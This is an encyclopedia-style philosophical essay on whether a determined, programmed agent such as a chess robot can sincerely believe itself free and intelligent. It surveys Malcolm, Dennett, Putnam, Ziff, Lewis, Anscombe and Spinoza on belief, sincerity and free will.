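# Whether a mechanistically determined agent can sincerely believe itself free and intelligent

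## The question and the words it turns on

The question of whether a mechanistically determined agent can sincerely believe itself free and intelligent draws on the philosophy of mind, free will and language. An agent is mechanistically determined when its every act follows from its earlier state, its inputs and fixed rules or laws. A computer running a fixed program is such an agent, and so is a person if the laws of nature are strict enough. People nevertheless believe that much of what they do is up to them. Philosophers disagree over whether a fully determined agent could hold such a belief, mean it when saying so, and be right. The human version of the question is at least as old as the Stoics, who thought that causes determine every human choice but that our actions are still up to us. Machines entered the argument much later, and they are in one way better examples than people because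 we can stipulate that the program is fixed.

Suppose a chess robot has a fixed program, a mechanical arm and a loudspeaker. Before a move it says, "I could castle or push the pawn; it is up to me." It castles, then says, "I worked that out myself." If it faces the same position again, with the same time on the clock and the same contents in its memory, it will castle and say the same things again.

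This scene raises four questions: whether such a system can believe anything, whether it can believe itself free and intelligent, whether it can mean it when it says so, and whether the belief can be true or at least reasonable. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The robot might believe that a bishop is attacking its rook but have no beliefs about itself, because a program can rate positions for White and for Black without representing the machine doing the rating. If it does believe that two moves are open to it, the words from the loudspeaker may have no connection with that belief; perhaps a technician recorded them and set them to play before every tenth move. Even if the robot speaks because it believes what it says, it can be wrong, like someone who gives a stranger the wrong directions in good faith. And a false belief may be reasonable if the evidence available to the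 believer supported it.

### Determined and programmed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if and only if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the universe at some past moment, together with all the laws of nature, entails every true statement about what happens later.

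Determinism does not imply fatalism, the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the opponent's bishop had stood elsewhere, the robot's calculation would have run differently, and it might have pushed the pawn instead of castling. Determinism also does not mean that anyone can predict the future. A being that knew P and L completely and had enough intellect could in principle deduce it, but no finite creature inside the world is in that position, and even the robot's programmer may have no way to learn its next move except to run the program.

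Physics has not settled whether our world is deterministic, and the standard interpretation of quantum theory treats its basic laws as probabilistic. This matters less here because of a fallback the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, "near determinism", on which chance operates among the smallest particles while large objects, including human bodies, still behave deterministically. A chess computer made of quantum parts still executes the same instructions in the same order. However, no short list of prior events strictly guarantees an action, because something from outside can always intervene. A power cut, for example, would have stopped the robot from castling. "Its every act follows" therefore has to mean that each act follows when the hardware works and the list of inputs is complete.

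An agent is programmed, and not merely determined, when a designer chose the rules that determine it. A person in a deterministic world that started from conditions nobody intended would be determined but not programmed. The robot is both determined and programmed. Some philosophers have thought that this difference matters. Thomas Reid argued in 1788 that if another being causes a person's choice, directly or through instruments, the choice is "the act and deed of that being". By that standard, the robot's castling was the programmer's act. The same worry lies behind a case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy in which someone brainwashes a woman called Allison during a nap, so that she wakes wanting to walk her dog. Nothing prevents her from doing what she wants, yet we hesitate to call the walk free.

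A critic of the robot can slide from objecting to its programmer to objecting to determinism, but these are separate complaints. If an exact copy of the robot came together by accident, its rules would have no author. That should satisfy anyone who objected to the programmer, but not anyone who objected to determinism, because the copy would be just as determined as the original.

### Three accounts of belief

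Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude we have when we regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). Believing something takes no reflection; most people believe at this moment that they have a head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out several rival accounts of what it takes to have a belief. Three of them would lead an investigator to look for beliefs in quite different places in the robot.

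Representationalists hold that believing something means having an inner representation of it that plays the right part in guiding thought and action. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines it with others and produces an answer. The representation must be available for inference and for working out means to ends, not just stored. A representationalist would therefore look inside the chess program for a structure that stands for "castling and the pawn push are both available to me" and check whether the program uses it to select moves, because text that is only sent to the loudspeaker would not count as a belief.

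Fred Dretske, who held a view of this kind, considered marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets that steer them away from oxygen-rich water. The magnet has the function of indicating a direction, but Dretske denied that the bacterium has beliefs in the full sense, because it lacks an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through learning. A chess program that never learns might also lack beliefs in this sense. Dretske regarded exactly where to draw the line as a matter of terminology.

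Dispositionalists hold that to believe it will rain is to be disposed to agree when someone says so, to rely on it in making plans, and to show surprise at a dry afternoon. One of their examples is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on in his head. A dispositionalist would test whether the chess robot spends time comparing moves when it has several but not when it has only one, and whether it answers "no" if a spectator asks whether castling was forced. Many recent dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as a tendency to *feel* surprise. If these are required, the robot cannot have beliefs unless it has experiences, which makes the matter much harder to decide. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why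 beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that adding private reactions does not save the dispositionalist account.

On the remaining account, an agent has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, one of its two best-known defenders, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics to it, assume that its parts will work as designed, or credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs just when its behaviour is hard to predict in the first two ways and fairly easy to predict in the third, and having beliefs involves nothing more. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine therefore has some beliefs.

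This makes one of the four questions easy but leaves the next one hard. Supposing that the robot believes you will not give up a rook for a pawn helps us predict its moves, but supposing that it believes itself free does not. To attribute that second belief, an interpreter would need other behaviour, such as the robot's answers to questions about its own play or what it does when somebody else takes control of the arm.

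Eliminativists say that belief belongs to a mistaken folk theory of the mind and that, strictly speaking, nobody believes anything. If they are right, the robot's lack of beliefs doesn't distinguish it from its opponent.

### Believing it of oneself

A self-belief is a belief that an agent holds about itself as itself, and would express with the word "I". The qualification "as itself" matters because an agent can have a belief about itself without realising that the belief is about itself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and Perry eventually realised that he was the shopper he was looking for.

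Perry had believed from the start, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was about him, but it kept him pushing his cart. He stopped when he came to believe something he would have put as "I am making a mess". No other description of him explains this on its own. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we add that he believed himself to be John Perry, and that addition brings back the "I". Perry adds a variation with mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees his own reflection, takes it for another shopper, points and says truly, "He is making a mess." Although he has picked out the right man by sight, he speeds up instead of stopping.

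Perry concluded that we have to distinguish what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who has been ready to say "I am making a mess" on seeing sugar on the floor has been in the same belief state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. You can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but not by being in the state that would lead him to check his cart.

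Perry's lesson also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot is Unit 7 in a tournament, and its memory holds a list of the competing machines with the entry "Unit 7 has two good moves". If nothing in the program links that label to the arm the robot controls, then the entry, like Perry's thought about the shopper with the torn sack, is accurate and about the right individual but has no bearing on what the robot does next. A self-belief would be a state that does bear on the robot's own next action. It would belong to the robot's self-model, the part of its picture of the world that represents the robot itself. Nothing in Perry's story rules out a machine with such a state, though he was not writing about machines.

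Ruth Millikan disputes Perry's account of why "I" matters in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argues that the relations to the world an agent must take into account in order to act are not, in general, the kind that a word like "I" or "here" has to what it refers to. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that some indexicals are essential in his own sense of the term. They disagree about how such words are linked to action, but their disagreement doesn't make the entry about Unit 7 any more useful to the robot.

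### Meaning it

The usual account of sincerity comes from the philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, which classifies the things people do in speaking, such as stating, promising and ordering. Someone who states something expresses the belief that it is so, someone who promises expresses an intention, and someone who apologises expresses regret. A liar who says "the shop is shut" while believing it is open still expresses the belief that it is shut, which is why it sounds odd to say "I state that the shop is shut but I do not believe it". Searle calls the expressed state the sincerity condition of the act. An assertion is sincere when the speaker has the belief it expresses.

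That condition does not require an assertion to be true. Searle treats truth separately, through what he calls direction of fit. He borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, again set in a supermarket. A man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper was supposed to make his purchases match his list, while the detective was supposed to make his list match the purchases. Assertions are like the detective's list because they are meant to fit the world, and when they don't, the fault is in the words. A detective who honestly writes "bacon" when the man took pork chops has made a mistake but has not lied. The robot could be making the same kind of mistake when it says "it is up to me."

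The utterance might also not be an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing. The technician's recording, played before every tenth move, is more like sleep-talking than lying. So anyone who denies that the robot is sincere should also say whether it is insincere or has not asserted anything. Only something with beliefs can be insincere, since a liar must believe something other than what he says.

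### Free and intelligent

"Free" is the most ambiguous word in the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), early modern philosophers mostly agreed that a free agent can act differently from how it does and decides for itself what to do. Some of them understood deciding for oneself in a further sense, which is useful to treat separately.

Freedom as open alternatives is being able to do more than one thing in one's situation. Freedom as authorship is acting from one's own reasons and wants, whether or not one could have acted otherwise. The Stoic Chrysippus had something like this in mind when he said that actions are up to us if they come about through us, by way of our own choices and view of the options, even though those choices have causes. Freedom as exemption is making choices that causes do not fix. The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus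 claimed this freedom for the will when he said that nothing other than the will is the total cause of what it does, and that at the very instant it wills one thing, it can still will another.

Of the robot's two sentences, "I worked that out myself" claims authorship, while "It is up to me" seems to claim both alternatives and authorship. Robert Kane, in a passage that *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* quotes, finds both ideas in the same phrase. We can set exemption aside because we stipulated that the robot is determined. If it believes that no causes fix its choice, it believes something false, and no party to the debate needs to say otherwise.

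"I could castle or push the pawn" is harder to assess because of the word "could". Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and others took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had preferred to. On that reading the robot is right, because it would have pushed the pawn if its evaluation had scored that move higher. Reid and other critics replied that a free agent must also have been able to *prefer* otherwise, which the robot could not have done given the same position, clock and memory.

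Compatibilists hold that an agent can be both determined and free. Incompatibilists deny this, usually arguing that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature. The two sides may mean different things by "free". A compatibilist who defends freedom as authorship has not yet contradicted an incompatibilist who says that determinism rules out freedom as exemption.

An agent is intelligent, in the sense used here, to the degree that it can use information to find ways to achieve its goals in varied situations, including new ones. The robot's intelligence is therefore narrow, however well it plays chess. Whether it worked out its move, as it claims, depends on how it chose the move. Chess programs often store a list of standard opening moves. If the robot castled because the list gave that move, it looked the move up rather than working it out. If it compared the positions that would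 follow from castling and from the pawn push, the claim has some basis. Both procedures are equally determined, so determinism does not settle whether the claim is true.

### The four positions

Some philosophers hold that a mechanism cannot believe anything for reasons, so the robot's words express no belief. Others think the robot sincerely believes what it says but is wrong, like the thrown stone that Spinoza imagined thinking itself free. Others argue that a machine that chooses by weighing its options will come to believe itself free, because it has to treat those options as open while it weighs them. Compatibilists can say that the robot's belief might be true, provided the robot has enough of the capacities that freedom requires. The claim about weighing options concerns how the belief arises, so it is compatible with the belief being either true or false.

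## The view that a mechanism cannot hold beliefs for reasons

If a mechanism cannot believe anything for reasons, then the robot that says "I worked that out myself" is neither right nor wrong about itself. Its words would be no more honest or mistaken than the creak of a door. The philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) gives the fullest argument for this conclusion in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, though his argument is about people. He argues that if the human body were as complete a causal system as a gasoline engine, nobody would have any beliefs, intentions or purposes. If the argument works for people, it should also work for the robot, whose determinism we have stipulated.

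### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm used "mechanism" to mean the view that states of the nervous system, together with general laws, are enough to explain every bodily movement except those produced by outside forces. These explanations all have the same form and make no reference to desires or purposes. Whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement; this organism had that structure and was in that state; therefore it made the movement.

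Everyday explanations of action cite what a person wants and believes. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder. He wanted his hat back, he believed he had to climb to get it, and nothing stood in his way. This explanation relies on the general principle that anyone who wants something, and believes a certain act is necessary for getting it, will do that act unless there are countervailing factors, such as a fear of ladders. Malcolm, following Charles Taylor, thought this principle is true because of what the words mean. If the man had a ladder, no fear of heights and no other reason to hold back, and he still stayed on the ground, we would conclude that he did not really want his hat. A neural state and the raising of a hand are not connected by meaning in this way, so only observation could tell us that one follows the other.

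Because of this difference, the two kinds of explanation can't be reconciled by making purposes depend on neurons in the way that one physical regularity depends on another. Going without food makes people hungry, perhaps only because it causes a chemical condition in their tissues. In that case, people who went without food but didn't develop the condition would not be hungry. But a truth about meaning can't fail to hold, so it can't depend on a law of nature in this way. For the same reason, no discovery about neurons could refute it. Malcolm thought neurology could show at most that the principle never applies to anyone.

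Malcolm argued that if the man's neural states were sufficient for his movements, he would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way without wanting his hat. A cause has to make a difference to its effect, so the wish would not have caused the climb. The same would hold for every wish and every movement, so desires and intentions would never cause anything that anyone does. Malcolm thought purposes and intentions could not exist without having any effects, because our concepts of them are so closely tied to behaviour. He concluded that a consistent mechanist must say that nobody has intentions, desires or beliefs.

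People do some things intentionally but for no purpose, such as rocking in a chair, which left a gap in the argument. Malcolm replied that even purposeless activities have purposive parts. Someone who paints a wall for no reason still dips the brush in order to paint. If nobody ever does one thing in order to do another, nobody intentionally paints a wall, and he found it highly plausible that nobody would do anything else intentionally either.

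Malcolm argued that asserting something is an intentional act and that mechanism rules out intentional acts. If mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, so anyone who asserts it provides a counterexample to it. He compared this with the statement "I am unconscious". A person can't assert that of himself without absurdity, although a nurse can assert it of him, but nobody at all can consistently assert mechanism. Malcolm added that someone who accepted mechanism about himself could not have rational grounds for it. Something might cause him to say that mechanism is true, but that cause would not be *his* reason for saying so.

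Malcolm granted that mechanism contains no contradiction and that science should be able to confirm it. He did not conclude that mechanism is false, but called the result an antinomy that may have no solution. In *How is mechanism conceivable?*, Charles Taylor also treated the question as an antinomy because there seem to be solid arguments on both sides.

Much of the paradox disappears when we apply the argument to the robot. To be consistent, a human mechanist has to hold that mechanism is true only of others, which Malcolm regarded as a form of solipsism. But a spectator at a chess tournament can call the robot a mechanism without saying anything about herself. If Malcolm's reasoning is sound, she can add that the robot has no beliefs, and that when it says "it is up to me", it is no more making an assertion than someone mumbling in their sleep.

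### Whether the two explanations compete

The argument depends on the step from "his neural states were sufficient for the climb" to "he would have climbed without wanting his hat". Malcolm was unsure of this step, and admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved that complete physical and purposive explanations of the same movements are incompatible. He hoped that his paper might provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

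Even if certain states were sufficient for a movement, it does not follow that the movement would have happened without the wish, because those states might not have been present without it. The voltages in the robot's circuits are sufficient to make its arm castle. But the robot stores its scores for the two moves as voltages, so if it had scored the pawn push higher, the voltages would have been different and the arm would have pushed the pawn.

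Malcolm considered three ways of establishing a similar dependence in people, and rejected all of them. The first is to identify the intention with the neural state. He thought this made no sense, because nobody could discover where in a brain an intention is. The second is to say that the neural state causes both the intention and the movement. He objected that the state that makes people climb ladders might then always give them the intention *not* to climb, which he regarded as a conceptual absurdity. The third is to define having the intention as behaving in certain ways. He said this fails because there is no complete list of the things that can stop people from acting on their intentions, and many of those things are further desires and beliefs.

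The complaint about absurdity is the best of these, but it only works against people who think an intention is something extra that accompanies the neural state. Suppose that part of what makes a state an intention to climb is that it tends to lead to climbing. Then no state that regularly led to climbing could be an intention not to climb, so the connection in meaning between intending to climb and climbing would hold even if the state were physical. We don't have to define intentions by behaviour alone to say this. In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) agreed with Malcolm that we cannot translate talk of psychological states into talk of behaviour without bringing in other psychological states. He did not think this excluded machines, because a machine's internal states can also stand in the required relations to one another.

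One of Malcolm's own examples shows why the argument is appealing. A small boy runs after a ball, and a neurological technician predicts or even controls every movement of his legs "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball". We would hesitate to say that this boy was chasing the ball. But Malcolm had already allowed that sounds, smells and other outside stimuli affect the nervous system. In an ordinary boy, the position of the ball affects his eyes, his eyes affect his nerves and his nerves move his legs. A technician who predicts the movements from the nerves alone is using states that the ball helped to produce. A technician who controls the legs has broken the connection between the ball and the boy's movements. We hesitate to call the movements "chasing" because of that break, and we would have no such reason to hesitate if the chain of causes were intact.

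Daniel Dennett replied to Malcolm in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), using the three ways of predicting behaviour that also underlie his account of belief. An opponent who expects a chess computer to protect its queen assumes that the machine is rational, while an engineer who traces its currents does not need that assumption. The engineer's explanation does not deny that the machine is rational, so it gives the opponent no reason to abandon her assumption. Dennett accepted that a physical explanation sometimes displaces a rational one, as when we find that someone's behaviour comes from a malfunction. If a brain tumour makes a man repeat an accusation whatever anyone shows him, we stop arguing with him and call a doctor. We do this because evidence has no effect on his accusation, and not because the accusation has physical causes, since accusations that people make on good evidence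 have physical causes too.

A defender of Malcolm could say that Dennett has shown only that it is useful to treat the computer as if it had reasons. This is a serious objection to Dennett's account of belief. But the point about the voltages does not depend on that account, and it is enough to show that sufficient physical causes for behavior do not imply that beliefs play no part in it.

### What the programmer chose

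The philosopher Paul Ziff raised a different objection. In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), he held that only living creatures can literally have feelings, so "the robot feels tired" makes no literal sense whatever the robot does. He took a similar view of reasoning and intending. He thought a robot might voice an apology but could not literally make one. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that this argument does not depend on any particular technological premise. Building better robots would therefore not refute it.

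One of Ziff's main arguments was that robots do what their makers program them to do. Douglas Long (2010) gives Ziff's examples in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*. A maker could build a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather, or one that cries out in pain when someone gently caresses it. What the robot does depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". On this view, when the chess robot takes credit for its move, a listener learns that somebody wanted it to talk that way, but nothing about what it believes.

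That is true if the words come from a technician's recording. But a fuel gauge also does what its designer chose, and it still shows how much fuel is in the tank because the designer connected the needle to a float instead of painting it in one position. A programmer could similarly make the robot's "I worked that out" depend on whether it had compared the two moves or taken one from its list of openings. These examples show that a designed system's reports can carry information about the system. They do not show that the robot has beliefs, since the gauge has none.

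Putnam discussed an argument related to Ziff's, that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a phonograph record plays music, and that when we laugh at its joke we are really appreciating the programmer's wit. He agreed that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were a library of routines, each imagined in full detail by the programmer. But a robot might instead begin as helpless as a newborn baby, grow up among humans and eventually invent a joke. Its programmer would have invented a system that could one day produce jokes, and may never have thought of this one.

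Putnam also observed that the idea of a person does not rule out having a maker. We might discover that we are artifacts and that our superintelligent creators anticipated everything we say. If the argument from programming were sound, that discovery would show that we had never been conscious. Ziff could reply that living artifacts would still be alive, and in a conversation Putnam reports, he said that structure, not behaviour, decides what is alive. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to be full of gears and vacuum tubes, we call it a clever mechanism. Putnam accepted this for plants, which do little, but thought that the organisation of behaviour should count for more in things that act like animals. He added that most English speakers can imagine a robot that thinks or falls in love, which they could not do if "living" were part of the meaning of these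 words as "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor".

Long agrees with Ziff and offers a deeper reason. He argues that a robot may respond sensibly to its surroundings but has no reasons, interests or concerns beyond those of its designers. He discusses ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a therapist by picking out key words in a client's statements and building questions from them. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg had pointed out that a human therapist says things for reasons, in pursuit of therapeutic aims, while ELIZA had no aims. He thought its basic problem was that it couldn't care. Rosenberg thought a future machine might have interests of its own, but Long denies that anything not alive could have them.

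"Reason" can mean either a purpose or a ground, and Long's objection is stronger for purposes. The robot's belief that a bishop is attacking its rook can rest on the position of the pieces even if the robot does not care about winning. But people assert things to inform, boast or reassure, and if nothing matters to the robot, it is hard to see what it could be doing when it announces that the move was its own work. We could therefore grant that the robot has beliefs and good grounds for them, but still doubt that it asserts them.

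### Putnam's robots

Even if a report depends on the right inner state, the dependence might be too crude to count as having a reason. Putnam's best-known contribution to the argument, *Minds and Machines* (1960), bears on this. He argued that the puzzles of the mind-body problem are linguistic and logical, and that they also arise for suitable computing systems.

Putnam's 1964 paper describes a community of robots that speak English, reason from experience and construct theories, but know no more about their insides than an ancient Greek knew about the nervous system. When a robot sees something red, it goes into a certain internal state and calls the thing red. If it later discovers that the thing was not red, it says "well, it looked red", so it distinguishes how things are from how they look. But it never says "that looks as if it looked red, but it doesn't really look red", because any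 state it cannot tell apart from "looks red" counts as "looks red". People don't say this either, and Putnam thought the reason was the same. We can explain it by how such statements work, without supposing that anybody has direct access to an inner realm.

After some centuries, robot scientists discover that whenever something looks red to one of them, flip-flop 72 is on. (A flip-flop is a circuit that stays in one of two states until something switches it.) A robot can correctly say "it looks red" whenever the flip-flop is on, even if it has never heard of flip-flops, but it can give no reasons for saying so. It can reasonably say "flip-flop 72 is on" only when it has worked this out from theory and observation, and then it can give reasons. Some robot philosophers argue that seeming to see red just is having flip-flop 72 on. Others reply that the two statements differ in meaning, so the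 states must be different too. Human philosophers have had the same argument about sensations and brains.

Putnam concluded that this problem must arise for any computing system that uses language and constructs theories, has sense organs and can perform experiments, and at first knows its own physical make-up only superficially but comes to know it through empirical investigation and theory construction. The chess robot falls well short of these conditions because it constructs no theories and investigates nothing. A robot that met them could say "I could castle or push the pawn" without knowing which circuits held the two moves. Its ignorance of its circuits would be no more evidence against its understanding than our ignorance of neurology is against ours.

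According to Putnam, the philosopher Kurt Baier made two objections in an unpublished paper. One was that a person says "it looks red" because she *knows* that she is having the sensation of red, not merely because the sensation triggers the words, while the robot says it because flip-flop 72 causes it to. Putnam agreed that a bare trigger is a poor model of a person's report, but he thought the same was true of a robot's. A robot's utterance could also depend on its grasp of the words, on something like a wish to inform other robots, and on a state that has the same role in its behaviour as knowing has in ours. The robot could say, correctly by its own rules, that it knows it has the sensation but doesn't know what a flip-flop is.

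Baier's other objection was that some experiences are painful or pleasant in themselves. Suppose a robot acts pleased whenever a certain part of it jangles. A programmer could rewrite it so that the same jangling made it act hurt, which suggests that the jangling was never really pleasant or painful. Putnam replied that a human brain could also, in principle, be altered to respond differently to a peripheral physical state. If the state is a highly structured condition of the whole brain, such a reversal may be impossible, and that could be true of robots too. He also found nothing intrinsically pleasant or painful when he examined his own experience.

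These replies do not show that the robots know or feel anything, and Putnam did not say that they did. He kept words such as "know" and "sensation" in quotation marks when he applied them to a robot. He then considered Oscar, a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as human beings, and found no good argument that we must, or must not, call Oscar conscious. If Oscar's community built robots of its own and wondered whether they were conscious, the builders would know all the physical and psychological facts about their machines, and we would see no reason to think they were missing a further fact. Putnam thought that we are in the same position towards Oscar. Whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat such robots as members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that they are conscious has no truth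 value. Putnam preferred to include them, because excluding them for having hard body parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

The claim that a mechanism *cannot* believe for reasons faces a difficulty, because Putnam's robots could draw every contrast between themselves and their own machines that Baier drew between people and robots. Our ability to draw these contrasts therefore does not prove that we have something robots lack. An opponent can still say that robots only act as if they had beliefs, and many people would say that what they lack is feeling. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) discusses the worry that a robot without sensations could never mean what it said, because it would never feel that it meant it. We could define "means what it says" to require feelings, but that would not change the fact that words get their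 meanings from their place in a highly complex network.

The chess robot also does badly by this standard. If it has only its two sentences, it cannot say who else might have worked out the move, or what it would be like for the move not to be up to it. The words mean something to the audience because they know the rest of the language. This is a reason to doubt that this robot means what it says, but not to doubt that a mechanism could.

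### Whether a caused belief can be rational

Malcolm's claim that a mechanist could have no rational grounds for mechanism has earlier precedents. In *When I Am Dead* (1927), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane reasoned that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. They might be sound chemically without being sound logically. He would then have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms. Haldane withdrew the argument in 1954.

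C. S. Lewis developed this view at length in *Miracles* (1947) as an argument against naturalism, the claim that nothing exists outside the system of nature. In his example, we dismiss a man's fear of a dog if he fears all black dogs because one bit him as a child, but we take it seriously if he has seen people avoid the animal. Lewis generalised that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. He argued that if naturalism is true, such causes explain every thought, including the thought that naturalism is true. J. R. Lucas made a similar argument against determinism in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). He argued that, by their own account, determinists hold their view because of their heredity and environment and not because it is true, so we would have no reason to treat what they say as a rational argument.

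Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford in February 1948. She objected first that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. We have learned to distrust beliefs produced by irrational causes, such as prejudice and wishful thinking. The movement of atoms is merely non-rational, and learning that atoms moved when someone formed a belief gives us no reason to distrust it. She also distinguished the cause of a belief from its ground, both of which we introduce with the word "because". A complete history of a mathematician's brain might explain how she came to believe a theorem, but what justifies the theorem is its proof. We find out whether the proof is valid by checking its steps, and nothing in the history of her brain could make a valid step invalid.

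This is a good answer to the claim that a caused belief cannot be justified, but it does not yet explain how someone can believe a thing *because of* its justification. A juror might hear conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, yet believe she is guilty because he dislikes her accent. He has an excellent ground for his belief, but it is not his reason for holding it. Lewis rewrote his chapter for the 1960 edition and asked, roughly, what the existence of a ground has to do with anyone's coming to hold a belief if earlier physical events fully account for it. Anscombe later said that the new version came closer to the real depth of the problem, although she still found much in it to criticise.

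Her distinction needs a supplement, which the example of the robot can provide. Two copies of the robot could each have the belief, or whatever corresponds to belief in a chess program, that a bishop is attacking its rook. In the first, a camera registers the pieces and the program works out the lines of attack. In the second, a faulty memory cell always produces that result, which happens to be correct this time. Both copies are fully determined, and both have the same ground available, since the bishop is there on the board. But only the first has its belief because of the bishop, and only the first would change its belief if we moved the bishop. Its belief has a kind of cause that the second copy's lacks, so a rational belief does not need to be free of causes.

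This also answers part of Lucas's complaint. He contrasted believing something because it is true with believing it because of the state of one's brain and surroundings. But the bishop is part of the robot's surroundings, and its position makes the robot's belief true. The answer works less well for beliefs about things nobody can observe, such as whether determinism is true. For those beliefs, a determinist has to say that training and criticism made people's brains reliable at following arguments, which is plausible but much harder to check than a camera's reliability.

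Part of the original worry remains, because the circuits respond to a voltage and would respond in the same way if it stood for something else or for nothing. Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that such a process never amounts to understanding. In it, a man answers questions in a language he does not understand by following rules about shapes. This is an objection to computation, so an opponent who accepts it does not need the premise that causes as such exclude reasons.

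### The installed belief

Suppose a programmer writes the line "I am free" into one robot. A second robot has no such line, but it records its own play, notices that it usually has several legal moves and that its choices vary with its evaluations, and concludes that it is free. Both say "I am free" when asked. Intuitively, only the second robot believes it.

If the line is only text for the loudspeaker, that is correct, for the same reasons that apply to the recording. A more ambitious programmer would store the line among the things the robot reasons from. Dennett considered a human version of this in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975). A surgeon inserts the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of a man called Tom. A friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and he says that he has a brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's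 name. Tom may be astonished at what he has said and take it back, or he may know nothing about this brother and insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett argued that the surgeon has not given Tom a belief in either case, because a single inserted sentence lacks the connections that a belief about a brother would have.

The programmer could install the connections as well. The robot would then infer from "I am free", for example, that it could have made another move and that its opponent did not choose for it. It is then hard to deny that the robot has the belief merely because somebody put it there. Parents and teachers put many beliefs into children who have no evidence of their own, and nobody concludes that the children don't hold them. Putnam made the related point that a surgeon who turns a criminal into a good citizen through a brain operation has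 not produced a monster if the man can still learn, develop and perhaps even become a criminal again.

A technician could test whether each robot's belief responds to evidence by bolting down its arm, or letting an outside operator choose its moves, and informing both robots. The second robot's belief passes if it stops saying that the move is up to it and starts again when the technician removes the bolt. The first robot's belief fails if it goes on saying "I am free" throughout. But the results could be the other way round, because an installed belief might later come to respond to evidence, as a child's beliefs do, and the second robot might reach its conclusion by good reasoning and then never reconsider it. Responsiveness to evidence is therefore a better test than origin of whether a robot holds a belief for reasons.

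Responsiveness to evidence is a test of whether an agent holds a belief for reasons, but it is too strict as a test of whether the agent has the belief at all. A man may be certain that his wife is unfaithful, rearrange his life around this and mean his accusations, although nothing she could show him would change his mind. We call him irrational, but we don't doubt that he believes it. Similarly, a robot could have a fixed belief in its own freedom that is well connected to its other beliefs and its actions, and perhaps be sincere without having a reason for the belief.

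Responsiveness also comes in degrees. A programmer could add a single rule that stops a robot from saying "I am free" whenever a sensor detects a bolt. That robot would pass the test with the bolt but fail the one with the outside operator. A robot that noticed both, and also noticed when its move came from its list of openings, would be responding to much more of what bears on its claim. Its evidence would still support some kinds of freedom better than others. The bolt and the operator bear on whether it has alternatives and whether its choices come from its own evaluations. But its record of play would not show whether causes fixed those evaluations, so if "free" meant exempt from causes, the robot would have no evidence for its belief.

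## The view that the belief is sincere but false

An agent may believe that it is exempt from causes without any evidence that it is. Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), a Dutch philosopher who held that everything happens necessarily, thought that people naturally believe this about themselves. In an October 1674 letter to G. H. Schuller, who had passed on objections from their friend Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, he used an imaginary stone to explain how people come to make this mistake.

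### Spinoza's stone

Spinoza asked Schuller to imagine a stone that can think as it keeps moving after a push has ended. The stone knows that it is striving, as far as it can, to keep moving, and it is far from indifferent to this effort, but it knows nothing of the push. Spinoza thought that the stone would believe that it was completely free and kept going only because it wanted to. He said that the human freedom everyone boasts of is no different, because people are conscious of what they want and ignorant of the causes that make them want it.

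An infant, he continued, believes that it freely wants milk, an angry child that he freely wants revenge, and a timid one that he freely wants to run away. A drunk man believes that he is freely choosing to say things he will wish, once sober, he had kept to himself. In each case a bystander can see causes that the agent overlooks. The drunk man is the best example of sincerity because, unlike the stone, he can say what he believes, and he would not be lying if he mistakenly insisted that nothing was making him say these things.

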